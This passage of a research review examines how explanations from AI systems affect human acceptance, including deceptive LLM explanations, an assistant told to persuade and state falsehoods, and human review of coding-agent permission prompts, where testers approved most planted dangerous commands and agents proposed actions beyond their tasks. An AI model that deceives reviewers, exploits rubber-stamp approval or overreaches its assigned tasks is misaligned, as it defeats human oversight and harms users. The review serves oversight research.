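*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring acceptance. Its 80 participants listened to 20-second clips of old Eurovision songs, read the lyrics, and guessed whether each song had finished first or last. They then saw an AI's predictions, which were right only half the time, and could change their answers. For 40 of the participants, each prediction came with a "bogus explanation". To make these, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and asked ChatGPT to explain why it pointed to a winner or a loser. ChatGPT wrote one explanation of each kind for every song. The explanations were full of content but gave no indication of whether the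 prediction was right.

In the abstract, Spillner and colleagues report that fewer people followed the AI's suggestions when they had explanations. Seven of 40 people with explanations changed at least one answer to match the AI, compared with 10 of 40 people without. A gap at least that large would turn up by chance more than half the time. People in both groups rarely changed their minds, switching on average in 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Because the study found no clear difference between the groups, it would be wrong to cite it as showing that bogus explanations reduce agreement.

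The two groups also differed before anyone saw a prediction. People in the explanation group took longer over their first guesses and got 70% right, against 63% in the other group, and three of them knew several of the songs, so they had better grounds for keeping their own answers. They still gave the AI somewhat higher trust scores, but only 31 people filled in that questionnaire. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery or the tempo, even though the AI was trained only on names, countries and lyrics.

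A recent experiment with hospital staff also found no change in acceptance. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) showed 16 people, mostly ward managers, six suggested changes to a shift plan with explanations and six without. A typical explanation was "reduction of overstaffing", which is true and relevant but adds little for someone who can see from the plan that the shift has too many nurses. On average, participants accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 of the six without. With only 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

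The participants also wore eye-tracking glasses, which showed that the explanations changed where they looked. The typical share of looking time spent on the advice rose from about 19% to 24%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from about 71% to 64%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. A more worrying interpretation is that people spent relatively less time on the evidence and more on the system's account of it. The researchers didn't report planting any bad suggestions, so nobody knows whether this would have led to mistakes. But the result does show that explanations can change how people review advice even when acceptance rates stay the same.

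### Does it depend on whether people can judge the answer?

These results could fit together if an empty reason helps when readers can't judge the output themselves and hurts when they can see that the reason is empty. The first half of this idea comes from *Explaining the Unexplainable*, in which Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) argue that people mostly ignore an explanation when they can easily tell whether the answer is right. When they can't tell, they need something else to go by, and the explanation is readily available.

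The researchers asked 162 people to predict whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. After each guess, people saw a prediction from a system called SAL3 and could keep or change their answer. SAL3 was a random classifier, and the researchers chose cases so that it was right exactly half the time. One group also saw explanations that were misleading rather than placebic, such as a statement that 86.36% of people with similar values were at low risk of a stroke. The percentages were real but had played no part in the prediction. When fewer than 60% of similar cases supported the prediction, the program instead listed features that would have changed the outcome.

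When SAL3 disagreed with people's first guesses, the odds that they would switch to its answer were 2.18 times as high with an explanation as without one. The 95% interval runs from 1.04 to 4.56, so the effect could be very small or very large. Among people with no confidence in their first guess, the estimated switching rate was about 71% without an explanation and 87% with one. Among the most confident, it was about 10% without and 14% with. People who saw explanations also trusted the system more.

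An empty reason shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether a particular output is right, but it may be evidence of how reliable the system is. If reliable systems can usually give a proper reason and unreliable ones often can't, a reader who notices an empty reason should trust the system a little less. A reader who doesn't notice won't make that inference and is left with a vague impression of competence.

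The table sorts the experiments by these two conditions. The middle columns contain judgments about the tasks, and others might judge some of them differently.

| Experiment | Could people judge the output? | Could they see that the explanation was empty or irrelevant? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues | Partly | Yes, on a careful reading | 4 of 10 accepted, against 0 of 10 |
| Correll and colleagues | With difficulty | With difficulty | Agreement up 13 points |
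| Ding and colleagues | Depended on the question | Only by checking | Trust perhaps up 0.1 to 0.3 points |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | With difficulty | No | Odds of switching doubled |
| Spillner and colleagues | Somewhat | Rarely | No clear difference |
| Rollwagen and colleagues | Yes, mostly | The explanations were true but brief | No clear difference |
| Nourani and colleagues | Easily | Easily | Perceived accuracy down |

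The results seem to fit the idea fairly well. Explanations raised agreement in both experiments where people could hardly judge the output. They made no clear difference to the ward managers, who know a lot about shift plans, and they lowered students' opinion of a system whose explanations were obviously silly.

Spillner's experiment fits the hypothesis less well. Participants got 63% to 70% right on a question with two possible answers, which is not much better than guessing, and most who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. The hypothesis therefore implies that they should have been easy to sway. It may be that *feeling* able to judge protects people, and that they have strong opinions about Eurovision songs whether or not their guesses are any good. Sadeghi and colleagues tested almost exactly that. They predicted that explanations would have a larger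 effect on people who were less confident in their first guess, but found no significant difference. (If anything, the largest jump came among moderately confident people, from under 25% switching to over 50%.) The estimate was very imprecise, so the prediction could still be right, but the only test of the first half of the hypothesis within a single experiment did not support it. Comparing different experiments gives much weaker evidence, because they also differ in their participants, the content of their explanations and what the researchers measured.

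The second half rests almost entirely on the cats and dogs, where the output was easy to judge and the explanations were also visibly bad, so nobody can say which of the two mattered. Ding and colleagues have some evidence against the second half. They compared people's ratings for the three questions before a check with their ratings for the three questions after it, and found no significant fall in trust even when the citation was random. Perhaps people didn't recognise that the web address was irrelevant, or did and didn't much care.

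For permission prompts, the most important case is a reader who can't judge the output and is given a plainly empty reason. A novice programmer who reads "this is needed to complete the task" under an unfamiliar command faces this case. Of the experiments in the table, only the salad study comes close to testing it, but the relevant group had ten people and the text also promised the best result. So far, the first half of the hypothesis is plausible, but the second is mostly a guess.

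A variation on Nourani's experiment could test both parts. Half the participants would see clear photographs and half badly blurred ones. Each label would come with no explanation, a circular one ("this is a dog because it has the features of a dog") or a technical-sounding irrelevant one. The researchers would count how many wrong labels people accepted and how many right ones they rejected. With about 100 people in each of the six groups, and one wrong label per person, they would have a good chance of detecting a 19-point effect like the one in the invented example earlier. Testing whether the effect differs between clear and blurred photographs would take considerably more people.

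### Placebic explanations as a baseline

The salad experiment shows why Eiband and colleagues wanted a placebic baseline as well as the usual one with no explanation. By the usual comparison, the real explanations raised acceptance of the salad from 0% to 40%, and a designer would probably have given the credit to the calorie figures or the certainty score. The placebic group also reached 40%, so there is no sign that the content did anything. (The numbers are far too small to settle that, but without the third group nobody would have thought to ask.)

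The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion in the other direction. In the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people who had practised with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who had practised with placebic ones (p = .0025). Their improvement over people who had received no explanations was not statistically significant (p = .07). The placebic group did slightly worse than the group with no explanations, so reporting only the placebic comparison would make the useful explanations look better. This is a good reason to keep both baselines.

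A placebic group also controls for everything else that comes with an explanation. In a chess experiment, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), most of the screen blurred whenever the AI agent displayed an explanation. The no-explanation group never had this interruption, so it differed from the other groups in more than the explanation. The placebic and useful-explanation groups both had the blur, so comparing them avoids this problem, and their satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly.

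Researchers have since applied the idea in experiments without human participants. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used two language models as stand-ins for readers of energy forecasts and included a placebic control. The explanations didn't make the models more accurate on any of five tasks. Lukassen and colleagues concluded that the presence of text, not its content, raised the models' stated confidence. But in one task, adding an explanation to the full set of data raised average confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which was not a significant change. The study may matter where one AI system reviews another, but it is poor evidence about people.

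A good placebic explanation is hard to write. If it makes a promise, as the nutrition app's did, the baseline contains a claim that could persuade people on its own. If it is obviously silly, it may annoy people and lower the baseline, which would make any real explanation look effective. The placebic explanation should also match the real one in length and tone. A researcher could check most of this beforehand by asking a separate group what they had learned from the text, much as Nourani and colleagues tried out their red boxes on 14 people before the main experiment.

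Eiband and colleagues also suggested that a placebic explanation might serve as a placeholder until a system has gathered enough information about a new user to give a real one. They worried, though, that companies might use empty explanations to deceive people, as some websites do with manipulative design. The placeholder is probably harmless in a meal planner, but it would be a bad idea in an agent that asks permission to delete files. The agent would be offering a substitute for a reason when it had none, and a blank field would be better for the reviewer.

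In Sadeghi's experiment, people switched to a random classifier's answer more often when they saw figures like "86.36%" than when they saw no explanation. The experiment made no other comparison, so the figures may have persuaded them, or any sentence containing "because" might have worked just as well. A third group given a placebic explanation, such as "SAL3 predicts a low risk because its analysis indicates a low risk", would have shown how much the false precision added.

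## Do fluent but wrong explanations from language models win acceptance?

Sadeghi's experiment used explanations from a template, but a language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, right or wrong. Several research groups have tested whether people accept more wrong answers when given such explanations.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about placebic justifications, because the explanations they test have content. People who accept a wrong answer to an integral after seeing a misleading worked solution have failed to reject a bad reason, but they may have read the whole argument and found it convincing. The experiments are therefore most useful where they show whether people respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence.

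In some studies, researchers had a model argue for every answer, right or wrong, so people could learn nothing from the existence of an argument, only from its quality.

### Exam answers with and without an argument

Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from the JEE Advanced, a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each person saw eight problems, four with right answers and four with wrong ones, and said whether each answer was correct. There were five groups of 25 people:

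- One group saw only the answer.
- One group also saw a one-sided post-hoc explanation. A second model wrote it afterwards, on instructions to explain why the answer was correct.
- One group saw the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that the first model had produced before answering.
- One group saw a short summary of that trace.
- One group saw a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer.

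The acceptance rates come from the paper, and d′ and c follow from them by the formulas used earlier for permission prompts.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
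| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

(The paper's precision and recall figures give slightly different numbers. Precision, P, is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, R, is the share of right answers that people accepted. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the share of wrong answers accepted is R(1 − P)/P. That comes to 53%, 58%, 55%, 52% and 47%, in the order of the table. Recall itself was 61% for the answer alone, 75% with a one-sided explanation and 76% with a trace.)

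Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", but their results don't fit that description. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4, while the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and didn't raise acceptance of wrong answers. An explanation that was persuasive but not informative would raise acceptance of both alike and leave d′ roughly where it was. Palod and colleagues also describe the two-sided explanation as the only one that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw a trace did this about as well as people who saw both sides and were just more willing to accept answers.

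None of these differences is reliable, because each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The 95% interval for the one-sided explanation's effect on wrong answers runs from about −10 to +18 points, and an experiment of this size would probably miss a true ten-point rise. The increases for right answers have p-values of about .04 and .03, but these treat every judgment as independent, even though each person made four. Any difference in d′ between two groups has a margin of error of about 0.5 either way. Explanations may well persuade people without informing them, but this experiment doesn't show that, and its results point slightly the other way.

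The paper's introduction also reports that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided explanation and 41.9% for the trace. The main text reports no significance tests.

The ratings of helpfulness are more worrying. Participants said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model wrote the one-sided explanation from only the question and the answer, so it couldn't have shown them how the first model reached that answer. The people in the salad experiment who felt they understood the nutrition app made much the same mistake.

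The published percentages for the traces are precise enough to recover the underlying counts. When people called a trace helpful, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones (43 of 51 wrong answers and 55 of 62 right ones). When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 11 of 49 wrong answers and 20 of 38 right ones. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided to accept its conclusion.

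Palod and colleagues also asked people how familiar each problem was. When people said they couldn't solve it, they judged 47% of answers correctly with no explanation, 51% with a one-sided explanation and 57% to 59% with the other three kinds. This fits the idea that explanations matter most to people who can't judge the output, though here the explanations seem to have helped. When people said they knew the answer immediately, the group with no explanation did best, at 80%, and the group with two-sided explanations did worst, at 61.5% (probably 8 of 13 judgments). Palod and colleagues conclude that two-sided explanations help most when people aren't confident. That was true of problems people thought they could solve given time, but the trace did marginally better on those they said they couldn't solve.

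Like Sadeghi's experiment, this one had no placebic group, so nobody can tell how much of the rise in acceptance came from the arguments themselves.

### Arguments for one side or both

People accepted 58% of wrong answers with a one-sided explanation and 47% with a two-sided one. Even if the judgments were independent, a gap that large would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. Acceptance of right answers also fell, from 74% to 68%, so much of the drop seems to reflect a general reluctance to accept answers.

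An example in the paper suggests why. The AI had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes someone could have made, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or integrating by parts incorrectly, but none that the AI had actually made. Much the same list would fit many other calculus answers, so it is close to a placebic argument for refusing. Such general doubt doesn't help anyone identify wrong answers, though it could still be useful when a wrong approval does much more harm than a needless refusal.

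Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested one-sided and two-sided arguments on 100 questions that people can answer for themselves. Half were about social situations and half about general common sense, and each had one right and one wrong answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was a bedroom. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer (a bedroom is a private space) and one against it (many people share theirs). People then rated the answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

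| Average plausibility | No argument | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, right answer | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social, wrong answer | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General, right answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General, wrong answer | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguing for a wrong answer made it seem nearly half a point more plausible, even though the arguments contained no new evidence about the situation and people already knew what bedrooms are for. More surprisingly, arguing for a right answer made it seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it sound merely plausible. If so, an agent that gives a reason for an obviously harmless command could make the programmer wonder what is wrong with it.

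Seeing arguments for both sides didn't restore people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Without arguments, the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers was 1.8 points for the social questions and 1.9 for the general ones. With both arguments, it was 1.0 and 1.5. However, the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters, and if the new raters avoided the ends of the scale, their gaps would be smaller whichever arguments they saw. It is safer to compare the new groups with each other. Two-sided arguments left about the same gap as arguments in favour for the social questions (1.0 for both) and a larger one for the general questions (1.5 against 1.1).

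The benefit of hearing both sides may depend on what people already know. People who can't solve an exam problem have little else to go on, so a list of objections might help them, or at least make them more careful. But a clever case against the right answer can only hurt those who already have it. The low score for two-sided explanations among people who knew the exam answer fits this, though it is weak evidence because it comes from only 13 judgments.

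### Which flaws do readers notice?

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence that a misleading explanation makes a wrong output more acceptable. In the study, 589 people rated how true 20 news headlines were, on a scale from 1 to 5. After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and people could revise their rating. About half the participants saw only the label, and the rest also saw an explanation. Around half of the feedback was wrong. The researchers generated the wrong explanations by having GPT-3, an early language model, complete "This is true because" for false headlines and "This is false because" for true ones.

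A wrong label on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72. Adding a wrong explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, making each effect a little over 40% larger. Both increases were statistically significant.

The title refers to a different comparison, in which wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. That analysis was not preregistered, and the result may partly reflect how far people's ratings could change. A reader who already rates a true headline as probably true can't raise that rating much when the AI agrees.

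An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), describes the same experiment but has 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings, compared with 589 and 11,780 in the published version. The earlier version also includes about 600 people who judged trivia statements, such as whether a plane's black box is black. Each participant in both versions gave 20 ratings.

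The trivia results make the finding look less general. Wrong labels had a large effect, lowering belief in true statements by 2.57 points and raising belief in false ones by 1.19, but wrong explanations added no significant effect. If explanations matter most when people can't judge the output, they should have had a bigger effect on the false trivia than on the false headlines, because people said they knew less about the trivia. Perhaps the label had already moved people about as far as they would go. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less convincing about things that don't matter to them.

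They also sorted the explanations by logical validity, counting an explanation as valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. People rated false headlines 0.35 points lower when a deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = .02), which is enough to cancel the explanation's average effect. The difference was not significant for true headlines. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". Its invalid explanation described a bus tour, which is somewhat related to the subject but wouldn't make the headline true.

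Danry and colleagues relate this result to placebic information, and it suggests that irrelevant reasons are less persuasive when people see that they don't support the conclusion. But it is little evidence about circular reasons, which are always valid in this sense because every statement implies itself. One of the explanations they classed as valid supported a false headline that Elon Musk had offered to buy and then delete Facebook. Apart from some remarks about the internet and Musk's wealth, the explanation just repeated that he had offered to buy Facebook. Each headline also had only one deceptive explanation, so comparing valid with invalid explanations also means comparing different headlines, some of which may have been harder to believe anyway.

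In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in some of the explanations they showed people. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest left out an important step, contradicted itself or included a detail that wasn't in the picture or description. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

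| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About two-thirds of people caught the contradictions and inventions, so most of them were doing more than checking that some reasoning was there. But most people did not notice when steps were missing. This matters for placebic justifications because "this is needed to complete the task" contains no false or contradictory statement to catch, so the reader has to notice that the useful part is absent. Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six AI models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of cases.

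The comparison is not exact. Some of the missing steps may have been too obvious to state, and a reader could notice a gap without calling it an error. On the other hand, the researchers asked people outright whether they saw an error. A permission prompt doesn't do that, so reviewers at work might catch even fewer errors.

People seem to have been more likely to look for flaws when the verdict differed from the answer in the benchmark the scenarios came from. The share who wrongly reported an error in sound reasoning rose from 4% when the verdict matched to 27% when it didn't, and the share who caught a missing step rose from 31% to 48%. Being suspicious of reasoning that leads somewhere odd is reasonable, but it also means that a reviewer who expects an action to be fine is less likely to find a flaw in the argument for it.

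A confident tone also reduced the share of people who reported an error to 40.5%, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Park and colleagues interpret this as weaker scrutiny. However, about 58% of people reported an error when the reasoning was flawed, so these lower averages presumably include sound reasoning as well, and some of the drop could be fewer false alarms. Tone made no significant difference to agreement or trust.

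People did better when they had something to compare an explanation with. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce reliance on wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Random citations had a worse effect in the study by Ding and colleagues, whose readers rarely checked them.

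In the experiment by Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) that Palod and colleagues cite, people saw only one explanation and trusted unfaithful explanations as much as faithful ones. Seeing two explanations side by side would at least let a reader notice where they differ, but a permission prompt normally gives only one reason.

### An assistant that keeps being wrong

All of these experiments treat each explanation as a separate event, but a programmer may work with the same agent for months. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied repeated use of the same assistant in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then got the assistant's advice on five of them. The assistant was right on the first four for some students and wrong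 on all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer. To make persuasion difficult, the researchers chose for this last question the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%.

Some students chatted with the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and was instructed to persuade them and allowed to say false things. Others saw one message that named an answer without giving a reason. About half of the students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer on the last question.

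| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Chat, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Overall, the assistant talked 42% of students out of a correct answer by chatting, compared with 17% for the bare message. That 25-point difference is a large effect for a wrong answer that comes with arguments, but a chat is much more than an explanation. The assistant could answer objections for up to five minutes, and across the experiments flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. A one-line reason in a permission prompt can do none of this, so it would be a mistake to expect a similar effect from one.

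Students who got no feedback didn't learn to distrust a bad assistant. The difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, and the two figures for bare messages are also close. An earlier experiment without feedback ended with a question the students were unsure about. On that question, an assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of them, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times, even though the students rated the wrong assistant as making more mistakes.

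The students could screen the assistant's arguments to some extent when they knew something about the subject, but apparently not when they were guessing. In the first two experiments, the opening conversations were about questions they felt sure of. When the assistant disagreed with them there, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the last question, where their confidence was low, right arguments lost this advantage, and in the first experiment wrong arguments did slightly better than right ones (82% against 76%).

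In a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and human advisers' advice 65% of the time. People may find software easier to refuse because they don't mind being rude to it, but if so, something else outweighed that effect here.

Reviewers of AI agents seldom get the quick, unambiguous feedback that helped these students. A programmer who approves a bad deletion may discover it weeks later, or never connect it with the approval. Feedback also protected students only from the assistant with a bad record. Of those who had just seen the assistant get four answers right, 67% let it talk them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who never learned how it had done. Most coding agents are right most of the time, so a programmer who keeps track of the results may be especially inclined to believe the agent even when it is wrong.

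## What do people approve when an AI agent asks permission?

Programmers who use coding agents approve nearly all permission prompts. In an earlier post, Anthropic put the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts at 93%, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. Users rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do, perhaps partly because more depends on a plan than on one command. But a programmer may reject a plan just to have the work done another way, without having spotted any danger, so the rates for prompts and plans don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

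The 97% also leaves out commands that run without a prompt, either because the user has turned prompts off or because the user has already allowed them. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that allows some shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

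To learn how many dangerous commands get through, somebody has to plant some.

### The swapped command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked with the agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command did not run.

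The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews commands in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and let through only 6 that testers had blocked.

A person who refused 3% of prompts at random would block 3% of the dangerous ones, so the testers could tell dangerous commands from routine ones to some extent, though they were very strongly inclined to approve. Calculating how well they could tell them apart requires knowing how often they refused harmless prompts, which Anthropic doesn't report. If they refused 3% of them, as ordinary users do, their d′ would be about 0.8, roughly half that of the invented "ordinary" reviewer at the start of this report.

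The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to programmers at work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. Someone who knows a project is a throwaway can reasonably approve a command that wipes it, but might reject the same command if it targeted their own files. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. It is unclear which influence was stronger.

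Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it published the study in the post announcing that the automated check would replace prompts by default. If it chose commands that the check handles well, the comparison makes the check look better than it is. But that wouldn't explain why people approved 86% of commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous, so the human figure is more reliable than the check's, at least as a description of people clicking through prompts in a test.

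### Does scrutiny fade over a session?

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time, which is hardly better than refusing 3% of prompts at random. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as they handle more prompts, and this is the best available measurement of it in people supervising an AI agent.

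The drop is large in relative terms, but it explains little of the overall failure. Testers who had barely started were already approving five out of six dangerous commands. If every tester had done as well as they did, the share blocked would have risen only from 13.6% to 17%.

Scrutiny could fade through habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. After 40 prompts that all turned out fine, a person may click "allow" on the next one before reading to the end. This is close to the script that Langer and colleagues proposed for the photocopier study. Scrutiny could also fade because people get tired, which rest would cure, though it might do little for habituation.

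The rarity of dangerous commands matters too, and it would affect even a reviewer who was wide awake. Suppose that a reviewer has a d′ of 1.5 and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a needless refusal as just as bad as a wrong approval. If there are R harmless requests for every harmful one, the share of harmful requests that this reviewer should block is

Φ(d′/2 − ln R/d′)

where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. When half of all requests are harmful, the answer is 77%. When one in ten is harmful it is 24%, and when one in fifty is harmful it is 3%. The reviewer's eyesight, so to speak, is the same in all three cases. Danger has just become so unlikely that a request has to look dreadful before refusing it is the better bet.

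This is the wrong policy for an agent with access to real files because a wrong approval can do much more harm than a needless refusal. If it is 49 times as bad, a reviewer who sees one harmful request in fifty should go back to blocking 77% of harmful requests, even though that means refusing about 23% of harmless ones. Few programmers would tolerate that many needless refusals for long.

In visual search experiments, people miss targets much more often when the targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

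Studies of doctors and web users show how people respond to frequent prompts outside the laboratory. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied the reminders that pop up in primary-care doctors' record systems. Each extra reminder in a visit made a doctor about 30% less likely to accept one, and doctors were also less likely to accept repeated reminders. The study found no sign that workload itself mattered, or that doctors gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert, so the problem may lie more in repetitive, uninformative alerts than in tired doctors. Akhawe and Felt (2013) looked at millions of browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which are very often false alarms, but through no more than about a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. People can take warnings seriously when they have learned that those warnings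 usually signal a real problem, but they learn to dismiss permission prompts when 97 in 100 are harmless.

The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, reports that software practitioners say they watch an agent more or less closely depending on the apparent risk of the task, their trust in the agent, and how rushed or tired they are. These are self-reports, and the study did not count what people approved. In an experiment with logic puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found that time pressure changed how people used an AI's help, and that the change depended a good deal on whether a person tended to overrely on the AI. Neither study shows how many more bad commands reviewers approve when hurried.

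But careful review takes time. Hossain and colleagues found that the median decision took 16 seconds with a conventional prompt and 39 seconds with the full log of earlier steps, and people rated the log as considerably more work. At 100 prompts a day, review would take about 27 minutes with the conventional prompt and more than an hour with the log. Skipping the log may be a reasonable choice for any single prompt but a bad one for all 100.

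### Who reaches the fiftieth prompt?

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so Anthropic's 17% and 5% figures come from different people. This could skew the comparison, because the testers still answering after 50 prompts may not be typical.

Testers who read every command get through fewer prompts in an hour than those who click at once, and this difference could produce the measured decline even if nobody's attention slipped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that just under half of the testers are readers who block 30% of dangerous commands and never reach 50 prompts, while the rest are clickers who block 5% throughout. The early group would then block 17% and the late group 5%, the same figures Anthropic found. If conscientious testers instead stayed longer, the bias would run the other way, and the true decline would be steeper than the measured one.

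Chance is a less likely explanation. Anthropic doesn't give the group sizes, but if there were only two groups, the overall rate of 13.6% implies that around 300 testers met the command late, and a 12-point gap between groups of that size would hardly ever arise by chance. The later commands probably weren't harder to recognise either, because the automated check blocked about the same share of them regardless of session length.

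Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the swap at random. If it did, it could largely settle the question with its existing data by comparing, among testers whose sessions went past 50 prompts, those who saw the dangerous command early with those who saw it late. Until somebody does this, approval fatigue is the most natural explanation for the decline and fits the evidence on alerts, but an unknown part of the decline may come from differences between testers who continued and those who stopped earlier.

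### Actions that nobody asked for

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people with no background in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Of these, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the person's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

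One group of 34 people decided on every action themselves. They approved 96 of 238 excessive actions (40.3%) and about 94% of the necessary ones. Their d′ was about 1.8, so they told the two kinds apart fairly well, and better than Hossain's volunteers did with a conventional prompt (about 1.3). For a second group of 44 people, a language model had already let 8 harmless actions through and left 10 for the person to decide, including all 7 excessive ones. A third group of 35 first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, and then decided only on actions that their rules sent back to them.

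| Excessive action | Decided on everything | Model let some through | Set own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
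| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

One very popular action, calling an airport, raises the average. The call costs nothing and might be useful, and without it the first group approved 32% of the excessive actions. Yan counted an action as excessive if the assigned tasks didn't require it, so an excessive action isn't necessarily harmful. A traveller who is offered insurance for $12, for example, may sensibly want it. The 40.3% is therefore not strictly a rate of overreliance.

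Some of the approvals are harder to defend because they contradicted participants' own earlier answers. Before the simulated day, participants said whether an assistant should do various things automatically, ask first, or never do them. In the group that set its own rules, 56 prompts concerned an action that the same person had said should never happen, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds on seeing the particular case, but it is odd to tell an assistant never to read your private messages and then let it do so ten minutes later.

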